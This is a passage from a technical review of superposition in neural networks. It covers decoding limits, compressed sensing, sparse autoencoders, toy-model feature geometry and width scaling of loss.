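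The estimate was accurate when failures were rare. When they are common, several readouts often fail on the same input, and adding up their probabilities counts that input more than once. This also happens at k = 2 when both values are equal, because a large overlap between the two active features makes both readouts fail. Vompa excluded settings with fewer than 100 failures, so the comparison doesn't test failure rates below 0.25%. The results were similar for directions drawn from random signs, Gaussian values and the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution.

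The Gaussian estimate is much tighter than the proven bound. For 13 active features in the running example and a tolerance of one half, the bound on the probability of failure is 1.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1, while the Gaussian estimate is 0.12. The estimate is twice the 0.06 in the table because it counts errors in both directions, including those that push an absent feature further below the threshold.

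### Correlated, unequal and chosen features

The simulations used active features that were random, equal in size and unrelated to W. Real features may be none of these.

If the directions are random, correlation between features doesn't break the guarantee, because a set of features that always occur together is as likely to be read correctly as any other set of the same size. But if the same 13 features occur together a million times, the network will read them correctly every time or wrongly every time, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether a few common sets happen to be readable.

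The guarantee fails when the directions reflect which features occur together. If 50 active features have an average overlap of just 0.01 with an absent feature, they add 0.5 to its readout, which is enough for a false detection. That average is less than a third of the typical random overlap, but it adds up across features instead of cancelling. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they often occur together. Reading an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" may then depend on controlling the interference.

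Unequal values make strong features easier to find and weak ones harder. Fletcher and colleagues measure this inequality with the minimum-to-average ratio, which is the smallest squared active value divided by the average squared active value. The sufficient width is inversely proportional to this ratio. For 13 equal features out of 10,000, the sufficient width is about 960. If one of the 13 has half the value of the others, the ratio falls to 0.27 and the width rises to about 3,600, even though the total interference is slightly lower.

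Finding every active feature requires that width, but a decoder can find the strong ones with less. Bajwa and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, thresholding gives no false detections and finds every active feature that is large enough compared with the average and the noise. Suppose 50 active features in 1,000 dimensions have the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/50. The interference has a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.22 for 50 features of value 1. A threshold of 0.17 keeps the expected number of false detections near 0.1, but it reliably finds only the four largest features, and it usually finds the fifth.

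An adversary who knows W can choose features whose overlaps add up to a false detection, and only the uniform guarantee protects against this. The previous section showed that five features are enough in the running example. Fewer than one in a hundred million sets of five produce a false detection, but 10,000 features form about 8 × 10¹⁷ such sets, so roughly six billion sets produce one.

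## Decoders that do more than one linear step

In the running example, thresholding the transpose readout becomes unreliable at about 13 active features. The errors come from interference, and without outside noise, interference depends only on W and the active features. A decoder with access to W can therefore estimate the interference and remove it. Even a single nonlinear step removes some of it.

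### What one ReLU can remove

The extreme example from Shi and colleagues has two on-or-off features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both features are active and cancel, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error on each feature is p². An on-or-off feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a share

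1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

of it, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. For small p, this is about 1/2 when only feature 1 is active and about −1/2 when only feature 2 is active, so it is off by about 1/2 in both cases. The estimate explains exactly half the variance of f₁ for every p. The ReLU decoder does better when p is below 1/3.

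This is consistent with the theorem by Garg and colleagues that a bias and an activation function don't lower the worst-case width. The theorem is about telling present features from absent ones on every allowed input, while the example is about average squared error. As in the triangle, the ReLU removes the false reading of −1/2 but doesn't make any new combination readable.

The difference in average error is just as large in the running example. With 25 active features, the best linear readout explains about 10% of the variance. A decoder that outputs 1 when the transpose readout exceeds 0.65, and 0 otherwise, makes about 0.5 errors per input, so it explains about 98% of the variance.

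### Finding a sparse list that fits

Thresholding treats each readout separately, whereas compressed sensing looks for a complete list of feature values that reproduces h. Infinitely many lists do this, because adding any list n with Wn = 0 to the true list f leaves h unchanged. The decoder therefore has to use the fact that f is sparse.

Two k-sparse lists differ in at most 2k places, so only one can fit a given vector if any 2k directions are linearly independent. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions meet this condition up to k = 500. However, trying every set of 50 features to find the list is infeasible, because there are about 10¹³⁵ of them.

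ℓ1 minimisation, also known as basis pursuit, avoids this search. Among all the lists that reproduce h, it chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently.

The triangle shows why this favours sparse lists. Its three directions add up to zero, so the lists that fit are f + t(1, 1, 1) for any number t. If f = (1, 0, 0), minimising the sum of squares gives the pseudoinverse's answer, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Minimising the sum of absolute values gives (1, 0, 0), which is f.

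With two active features, ℓ1 minimisation can fail. For f = (1, 0.4, 0), the candidate lists are (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t), and ℓ1 minimisation returns (0.6, 0, −0.4) because its absolute values add up to 1 instead of 1.4. If the decoder also requires non-negative values, t can't be negative, so the smallest sum is at t = 0, which gives the correct list. Knowing the sign of the features therefore raises the limit from one active feature to two.

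In general, a wrong list f + n can win only if the entries of n on the active features are at least as large, in total absolute value, as all its other entries together. A few entries would then dominate n. ℓ1 minimisation succeeds if W can't send such a list to zero, and the restricted isometry property guarantees this. W has this property of order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)|f|² ≤ |Wf|² ≤ (1 + δ)|f|²

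for every list f with at most s nonzero values. In other words, W nearly preserves the length of every sparse list. Vompa cites a theorem by Candès that order 2k with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, is enough. ℓ1 minimisation then recovers every k-sparse list exactly, and when h contains noise, a variant that allows for it keeps the error in proportion.

Random directions have this property once d is of order k ln(m/k). For any one list f, the ratio of |Wf|² to |f|² typically differs from 1 by at most about √(2/d), however many features are active. The probability that it differs by more than δ shrinks like exp(−c d δ²) for some constant c. The logarithm of the number of sets to cover is of order k ln(m/k), so a d of that order is enough for the union bound.

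This width has only one factor of k because the relative error in the length of the whole vector does not grow with the number of active features. The transpose readout requires a second factor of k because the error in each readout does grow with that number.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the width required for a million features with 100 active at about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. Both figures come from setting unspecified constants to 1. The sharper calculation below gives about 1,300 dimensions for ℓ1 minimisation on typical inputs, still far below 20,000.

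### The sharp limit of ℓ1 minimisation

ℓ1 minimisation doesn't get gradually worse as more features become active. It recovers nearly every input up to a certain k and almost none beyond it. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, explain this abrupt change with the geometry of polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of polygons.

If the feature directions and their negatives are treated as points, the smallest convex shape containing them determines which sets of active features ℓ1 minimisation can recover. It recovers a set with given signs when the corresponding points are the corners of a face of this shape. For the triangle, the shape is a hexagon. The points w₁ and w₂ aren't neighbours on it because −w₃ lies between them, so the method failed on (1, 0.4, 0). In 1,000 dimensions, most sets of 150 signed directions out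 of 10,000 form a face. This has no counterpart in two or three dimensions.

A later approach, which *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* (2019) describes, reduces the probability of success to a single geometric number. The transition lies where this number equals d, which gives

d = min over τ of { k(1 + τ²) + 2(m − k)[(1 + τ²)Q(τ) − τφ(τ)] }

Here Q is the Gaussian tail probability from the previous section and φ is the Gaussian density. The expression in square brackets is the average squared amount by which a standard Gaussian variable exceeds τ, counting zero when it doesn't. For m = 10,000 and d = 1,000, the solution is k ≈ 189. If feature values can't be negative, the factor of 2 disappears and the limit rises to about 241. For these values of m and d, the success rate should fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k rises from about 20 below the limit to about 20 above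 it.

These limits apply to typical inputs. Donoho and Tanner (2006) distinguish them from a "strong" threshold, below which ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse input. In the running example, the strong threshold for signed values is about 48. The table compares this threshold with the limits from earlier sections, all without outside noise.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
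| Transpose, threshold at one half | Every combination | 3 |
| Any linear readout, error below one half | Every combination | At most 33 |
| Transpose, threshold at one half | Almost every combination | About 13 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, signed values | Every combination | About 48 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, signed values | Almost every combination | About 189 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, non-negative values | Almost every combination | About 241 |
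| Exhaustive search for the sparsest list | Every combination | 500 |

Simpler formulas give lower limits on k. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010) quotes a sufficient width of 2k(ln(m/k − 1) + 1) for one fixed sparse list, which allows only k = 87 here. Proofs based on the restricted isometry property give even lower limits. *Compressed Sensing* (2010) compares three methods of proving uniform recovery, and the polytope method covers the largest range of k.

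The theory originally assumed Gaussian directions. Donoho and Tanner ran millions of linear programs with many other kinds of random matrix and found the transition in the same place, apart from small differences that shrank as the problems grew. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) proves that the transition is in the same place for a whole class of random embeddings. The result doesn't cover directions that a network has learned, which may be far from random.

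### Subtracting the interference

General-purpose solvers for linear programs are slow on large problems. Iterative decoders work with the transpose instead and apply it repeatedly. Given a current estimate f̂ of the feature values, they compute the residual h − Wf̂, which is the part of h that the estimate doesn't explain. Reading the residual with the transpose and adding the estimate back gives

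f̂ + Wᵀ(h − Wf̂) = f + E(f − f̂)

where E is the overlap matrix. The original readout had error Ef, so now only the remaining error f − f̂ causes interference. If this is smaller than f, the next readout is cleaner.

The method fails without a nonlinear step between rounds. If f̂ is the raw transpose readout, the right-hand side becomes f − E²f, the same correction that failed in the section on approximate inverses. The thousands of small false readings together cause more interference than the few active features did. Thresholding removes most of these false readings before the next round.

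Iterative hard thresholding updates all the estimates at once and keeps the k largest. The table shows how quickly this kind of decoder can work in the running example, with 100 features of value 1 and every estimate rounded to 0 or 1. Its values are calculated under the assumption that the remaining interference behaves like fresh Gaussian noise in each round, with variance equal to the number of remaining errors divided by d. The threshold follows the formula from the previous section, with the current variance in place of k/d.

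| Round | Interference | False detections | Missed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 12 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The first round misses almost half of the active features, but it removes enough interference for the later rounds to find the rest.

The assumption of fresh noise is too optimistic for plain iterative thresholding, because every round uses the same W and the errors become correlated. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) reports that fast methods of this kind tolerated substantially fewer active features than ℓ1 minimisation. The paper closed the gap with approximate message passing, which adds a multiple of the previous residual to the new one. This requires almost no extra computation and cancels most of the correlation.

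Matching pursuit finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts that feature's contribution from h, and repeats on the residual. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the values of all the features chosen so far after each choice. In the triangle with f = (1, 0.4, 0), the largest readout is 0.8, for feature 1. Subtracting 0.8w₁ leaves a residual on which feature 2 has the largest readout, and refitting both values then gives exactly 1 and 0.4.

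This approach works best when the active values are very unequal. In the earlier example with the values 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/50, a single threshold usually finds five features. Subtracting those five reduces the interference from 0.04 to 0.013. A proportionally lower threshold then finds about a dozen more, and a few more rounds find the rest.

A network could also reduce interference at the writing stage. Vompa describes a case in which a feature of value 1 would read as 0 because of interference, so the network stores it with value 2. This changes the other readouts too, so Vompa adjusts the stored values of all active features together by gradient descent. A one-step readout separated active from inactive features better with the adjusted values than with the original ones. The method requires the writing layer to have access to the list of active features before it stores them.

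### Limits on every decoder

No decoder can recover information that h doesn't contain, and identifying 13 active features out of 10,000 takes about 140 bits. If each of the d coordinates lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least r to be distinguishable, Shi and colleagues show that h can carry at most

d log₂(1 + 2R/r)

bits. If only the sign of each coordinate survives, h carries at most 1,000 bits in the running example. This rules out identifying every set of more than about 130 features, whatever the decoder.

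At k = 189, specifying which features are active takes about 1,350 bits, and ℓ1 minimisation also recovers their exact values. This recovery is possible in 1,000 dimensions only because the theory treats the coordinates as exact real numbers.

Noise limits the information in a similar way. The squared length of h is about k when the active values are 1, so the average per coordinate is k/d. If each coordinate also contains independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², Shannon's capacity formula limits the information to

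(d/2) log₂(1 + k/(dσ²))

bits. For 13 active features and σ = 0.1, this is about 600 bits, well above the 140 required. For σ = 0.25 it is only 136 bits, so no decoder can reliably identify all 13.

*On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* also considers the optimal Bayesian decoder, which uses the exact distribution of the feature values. This decoder has a transition between easy and hard problems. In the hard range, h contains enough information to determine the feature values, but the known efficient algorithms don't find them.

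Giving up linear storage could save space. Vompa points out that a layer could store the k active values together with the index of each feature, as a computer's memory does. This would take a number of dimensions proportional to k. But a small error in an index would make it point to an unrelated feature, whereas a small error in a sum of directions changes each readout only slightly.

### Sparse autoencoders as decoders

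In the terms used here, the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is a one-step decoder of features. It applies a linear step, then either a ReLU or TopK, which keeps only the k largest readouts. Vompa compares the TopK version to one round of hard thresholding with learned weights.

Vompa also tested two encoders that take more steps. IHT-SAE starts from the TopK estimate and refines it by iterative hard thresholding with learned step sizes. MP-SAE, which Costa and colleagues introduced, uses matching pursuit and starts from zero. Each step can add only one new feature, so MP-SAE ideally takes k steps, which requires knowing k. IHT-SAE can change up to k features in each step.

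On synthetic data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, Vompa varied the number of active features from 1 to 49 and measured how well each encoder identified them, with and without noise. Iterative refinement recovered them better than a single linear step. For comparison, ℓ1 minimisation with known directions and non-negative values would reach its limit at about 33 active features at this size.

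The results on real models were mixed. Vompa trained the encoders on one layer of CLIP, an image model, and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. Each autoencoder had four times as many entries as its layer had dimensions and allowed 32 active entries. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Added loss" is the increase in the original model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the hidden vector.

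| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.9% | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 more steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.9% | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 more steps | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.9% | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 more steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.9% | 0.041 |

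On CLIP, both iterative methods cut the added loss by roughly half or more. On Qwen3-4B, four steps of hard thresholding made almost no difference, and sixteen steps made the added loss about a third higher than the one-step encoder's. Matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, using about as much computation as sixteen steps of hard thresholding.

Vompa attributes the difference to the distribution of feature values. The language model's values include a few extreme outliers, which matching pursuit can subtract before they distort the smaller features. CLIP's values are more even. This explanation fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one layer from each model, so other differences between the models could also explain the result.

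The explained variance on Qwen3-4B is nearly the same for every encoder, even though the added loss differs by a factor of three. A few very large values probably account for most of the variance, so explained variance doesn't measure how well the encoders recover the smaller features. The added loss is more informative, but it measures how useful the reconstruction is, not whether the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

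### Unfamiliar combinations

A one-step encoder might handle familiar combinations of features well and fail on new ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true features and directions. In their simplest illustration, the training data contain feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but feature 1 appears with feature 3 only in the test data. An encoder trained this way may learn to detect feature 1 partly through feature 2.

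The larger experiments stored between 50 and 10,000 features in a smaller number of dimensions. They used FISTA, a fast iterative method for a version of ℓ1 minimisation that allows a small mismatch with h. When FISTA was given the true directions, a simple classifier trained on its estimates was about 97% accurate at detecting whether one chosen feature exceeded 0.5, even on the new combinations. Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoders' estimates did much worse, no better than those trained on the raw hidden vector.

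To test whether the encoder was the problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions each autoencoder had learned and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This barely helped. The learned directions differed substantially from the true ones, so even a good decoder was solving for the wrong features. The wrong directions were the main problem in these experiments, though Vompa suggests that the limits of a single linear step could explain such failures.

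*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that one linear step can recover features well when the directions suit it. They trained an embedding and a TopK encoder together, using the true feature values as the target. The recovered features stayed accurate until the width fell below about k ln(m/k). They measured how well the features recovered from one network predicted the activity of another, so the result shows good average recovery but gives no uniform guarantee.

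Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied FISTA with learned directions to two language models. They trained classifiers on the estimated features to sort texts, for example by topic. On Pythia-70M, FISTA's features gave 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for both a sparse autoencoder and the raw hidden vector. On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA's features gave 95.8%, the autoencoder's gave 94.6% and the raw vector gave 95.6%. These differences are small, and the test texts didn't contain combinations of concepts deliberately withheld from training. The researchers know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations in natural text.

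### Learning the directions

The guarantees for ℓ1 minimisation and the iterative decoders assume that W is known. Someone studying a trained network sees only hidden vectors and has to work out both the directions and the feature values. This is impossible without further assumptions, because for any invertible m-by-m matrix M, the directions WM with feature values M⁻¹f produce the same hidden vectors as W with f.

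Requiring sparse feature values rules out most of these alternatives. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite theorems that the directions are identifiable, apart from their order and scale, if the inputs are sparse and varied enough. Variety matters because the separate directions of features that always occur together can't be recovered from the data. If "Christmas" and "December" never appeared apart and always had the same relative strength, a single entry for both would fit the data equally well and be sparser.

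The usual way to learn the directions is to alternate between two steps. Starting from a guess at W, the algorithm estimates sparse feature values for a large batch of hidden vectors. It then holds those values fixed, adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, and rescales them to length 1. Each step can give the right result only if the other's result is nearly right, so the algorithm may settle on a poor solution even when the data determine the true one.

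Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that this alternating method worked well on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active at once, the correlation between estimated and true feature values rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. More data did not close the gap for sparse autoencoders. With 10,000 features, the alternating method also failed, its correlation falling to about 0.3.

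Shi and colleagues review work by Cui and colleagues showing that, in the cases they analysed, even a sparse autoencoder that solves its training problem optimally recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Chen and colleagues prove that a modified autoencoder can recover the features, but their proof assumes that the hidden vectors follow a particular statistical model.

Real networks offer no true directions to compare with, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as whether a description in words predicts when an entry is active. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

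## How the directions learned by networks compare with random ones

Most of the calculations so far are for random directions. In a trained network, gradient descent sets the directions, so they depend on how often each feature occurs, which features occur together, and which errors the loss penalises most. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied this dependence in networks small enough to inspect completely.

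### The 2022 toy model

The toy model compresses m feature values into h = Wf and then outputs ReLU(Wᵀh + b). This is the transpose readout with a learned bias for each feature, followed by a ReLU. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where f̂ᵢ is the output for feature i, and its importance Iᵢ determines how much errors on it count.

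One experiment had 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first.

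Two features in one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose that each is active with probability p, and that the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is at most 1. If the first feature gets the dimension to itself and the model always outputs the mean of the second, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If they share it as in the earlier example, with directions +1 and −1 and no bias, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when

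p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equally important features, this means p must be below 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important, p must be below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt switch between such arrangements in their calculations and in trained models.

With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, training arranged the features into small, regular groups. The table lists the identified arrangements, with a random embedding for comparison. The last column is explained below.

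| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Capacity per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | Several values | 3/8 |
| Random directions | 10,000 | 1,000 | About ±0.03 | 0.09 |

Different groups occupy orthogonal subspaces, so a feature receives interference only from its own group, unlike in a random embedding.

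Concentrating the overlap can help a great deal when m is not much larger than d. For example, 2,000 features fit into 1,000 dimensions as antipodal pairs. Their total squared overlap is the minimum for that many directions, but only a feature's partner can interfere with it. If 50 random features are active and values are never negative, a little over half of all inputs contain no complete pair, and the ReLU then reads every value exactly. With random directions, a threshold at one half would produce about 25 false detections per input. But pairs can hold only 2d features, so 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions need another arrangement.

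Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Even in that model, the shapes changed with the data. When one of five features in a pentagon became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When that feature became rare enough, the model stopped representing it, and the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

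Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as its squared self-overlap divided by its total squared overlap with all features, including itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Elhage and colleagues called this quantity "feature dimensionality". It is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others and, by convention, 0 for a feature the model has dropped. For unit-length directions, it is the reciprocal of 1 plus the sum of the squared overlaps with other features. In a triangle, each feature's two overlaps of −1/2 give 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

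The capacities of all features add up to at most d. To prove this, let G = WᵀW and let P be the projection W⁺W, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse. Since WP = W, we also have GP = G, so Gᵢᵢ = Σⱼ GᵢⱼPⱼᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Gᵢᵢ² ≤ (Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ²)(Σⱼ Pⱼᵢ²) = (Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ²) Pᵢᵢ

The last step holds because the squared entries in any column of a projection add up to that column's diagonal entry. Dividing by Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ² gives Cᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ, and the diagonal entries of P add up to the rank of W, which is at most d.

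An antipodal pair has a total capacity of 1 in one dimension, and a pentagon has a total of 2 in two dimensions, so both use all the capacity available. The 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a total capacity of about 909. A perfect arrangement would have a total of 1,000, so by this measure it would improve on the random directions by only about 10%.

Scherlis and colleagues note that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity is also the squared correlation between its value and its transpose readout. A capacity of 0.09 then means that the readout, after rescaling, explains 9% of the feature's variance. Capacity doesn't measure what a nonlinear decoder can recover.

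The definition can be used to calculate which features should share dimensions, at least in a simple model. Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network with squared activations that has to output a weighted sum of squared feature values. Sharing can reduce its loss only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance, and is high when the variable is usually near zero but occasionally large. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing requires p below 1/3. At p = 0.01, features share dimensions if their importance falls within a range whose upper limit is about 50 times its lower limit. More important features get a full dimension each, and less important ones get none.

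The best solution in this model puts all the features that share dimensions into one large block instead of many small polygons. This supports the suspicion that the shapes depend on the details of the toy model.

Overlapping directions also let an adversary change one feature's output through many others. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained similar models on attacked inputs and found that they stored fewer features. When 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were weak, the models dropped exactly the weak ones. This is not very surprising, since the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacks could be several times the size of any weak feature.

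Elimadi also reports that the remaining features tended to have overlaps adding up to about −1 and interprets this as a preference for antipodal pairs. But the overlaps of each feature in a triangle or a tetrahedron also add up to −1, so one can't identify the arrangement from the sum alone.

### Features that occur together

The early toy experiments mostly used independent features. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, training gave those features orthogonal directions if there was room. With less room, it placed them close together, so that their interference was positive, and with less still, it merged them into one direction that represented what they had in common. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions, which adds little error because they are never active at the same time.

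Placing correlated features close together can make interference useful. For example, two features that always occur together with equal values can be stored in one dimension using the same vector, of length 1/√2. If both have the value 1, h is √2 and each feature reads as exactly 1. Half of that reading is the feature's own signal and half is interference from the other. If only one were active, both would read as 1/2.

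*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* generalises this example. If all inputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space of feature values, W can be chosen so that WᵀW is the projection P onto that subspace. Then Pf = f for every input f, so the transpose readout is exact. The interference on feature i is (1 − Pᵢᵢ)fᵢ, which is proportional to the feature's own value. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, Pᵢᵢ averages 0.1, so on average nine tenths of a correct reading would come from other features.

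This solution also uses shorter feature vectors. Their squared lengths add up to d, which is 1,000 here, whereas those of 10,000 unit-length directions add up to 10,000. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours solutions that use correlations.

Real text only approximately fits into such a subspace. To see how training handles real text, the researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained autoencoders of the 2022 type to compress these lists. In one with 1,000 dimensions, the same number as in the running example, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. The direction for "Christmas" was close to that for "December", so a mention of December raised the readout for "Christmas".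 When all twelve months appeared, their contributions to that readout almost cancelled.

The model could hardly read out some words without context. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, it explained more than half of the variance in ordinary passages but close to none when the word appeared alone. The surrounding words improved the readout of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it.

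In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. That presumably leaves more than 5,000 words that did not reach it with either decoder.

The number of dimensions again affected how the directions were arranged. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, but weight decay restored the clusters. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a ring, the directions formed a circle in fewer than 6 dimensions, antipodal pairs in 6 to 10, and an orthogonal set in 12. This helps reconcile the clusters with the earlier finding that correlated features become orthogonal when there are enough dimensions.

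Not all the guarantees for random directions carry over to such arrangements. Lower bounds such as the Welch bound apply to any set of unit-length directions, trained or not. A uniform guarantee also holds if the trained W meets its conditions, but a few close pairs of directions can violate those conditions. If two unit-length directions have an overlap ρ, setting one feature to 1 and the other to −1 gives a hidden vector whose squared length is only 1 − ρ times that of the feature list. A single pair with an overlap above 0.41 therefore makes the theorem that uses the restricted isometry property to guarantee recovery by ℓ1 minimisation inapplicable.

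The fixed-set guarantee doesn't cover the common combinations, because they shaped W. These combinations may be easier to read than the random theory predicts, while "Beatles" on its own is much harder to read.

### Why more width might lower the loss

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its number of parameters. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference between features explains part of this pattern. If only feature j is active, it adds an error of about wᵢ·wⱼ to the output for each other feature i. The loss squares these errors, and the mean squared overlap is close to 1/d when there are many more features than dimensions. If every feature is stored and interference is the main source of error, the loss should therefore fall as 1/d.

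They tested this in toy models with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. To make the models store every feature, they added a term to training that pulled all the directions towards length 1. The loss was roughly proportional to (1/d)^α, where d is the number of dimensions, and the fitted values of α were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. When the models instead dropped most features, the loss depended on how often the dropped ones occurred, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

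The frequent features in these models had overlaps close to the Welch bound. Unless frequencies were very uneven, their overlaps also varied less in size than those of random directions. Rare features overlapped more. With very uneven frequencies, the exponent rose above 1.

Liu and colleagues then compared four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The fit had 18 parameters: the exponent, a common coefficient, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset, representing the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width.

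This agreement is weak evidence for the mechanism, because wider models in these families are usually deeper and have more parameters. Liu and colleagues derived a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models from two known relationships, in which loss scales as the number of parameters to the power −0.35 and the number of parameters scales as width to the power 2.52. The same data could therefore support an explanation based on total size. Liu and colleagues suggest that losses from limited depth may fall at a similar rate, but they did not vary width and depth separately. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism has yet to be established, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

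### When training drops features

The 1/d argument assumes that the network stores every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, examined when training leads a network to store every feature without the extra term. In one experiment, they used 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the first group grew until it contained every feature. At every width tested, the models stored more features than they had dimensions.

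The network stores the last features once its width d reaches order k ln(m/k), where k is now the average number of active features. This follows from comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from storing it. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active. A stored feature needs a negative bias to keep interference from producing false readings when it is absent. That bias has to be about √(2 ln(m/k)) times the typical interference, which is of order √(k/d). The bias also lowers the readout when the feature is active, which adds a squared error of order (k/d) ln(m/k). Storing the feature is worthwhile once this error is smaller than the feature's typical squared value.

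When 50 of 10,000 features are active, k ln(m/k) is about 265. The required width is this value up to a constant factor, so a trained model with 1,000 dimensions would probably store all 10,000 features. The width for ℓ1 minimisation has the same form, even though the toy model's decoder has only one nonlinear step. But the toy model's condition is much weaker, since storing a feature only has to reduce the average error, whereas ℓ1 minimisation recovers every value exactly.

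Guo and colleagues found that the loss depended only weakly on width below the critical width. Above it, the loss fell approximately as 1/d, as in the earlier study. The loss also grew roughly with the square of the number of active features. The earlier study had found a proportional increase, but it had tested averages of only about one to seven active features. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more space, and the model needed more width to store the rarest.

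### Overlaps in trained language models

In the output layer of a language model, each token has its own vector, which makes overlaps easy to measure. Liu and colleagues treated these vectors as feature directions and found that their mean squared overlap was roughly 1/d in all four model families. The data were noisy, so they did not fit a line. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so this result doesn't show that training improved the arrangement. It also provides little evidence about the features in the middle layers, which are not single tokens.

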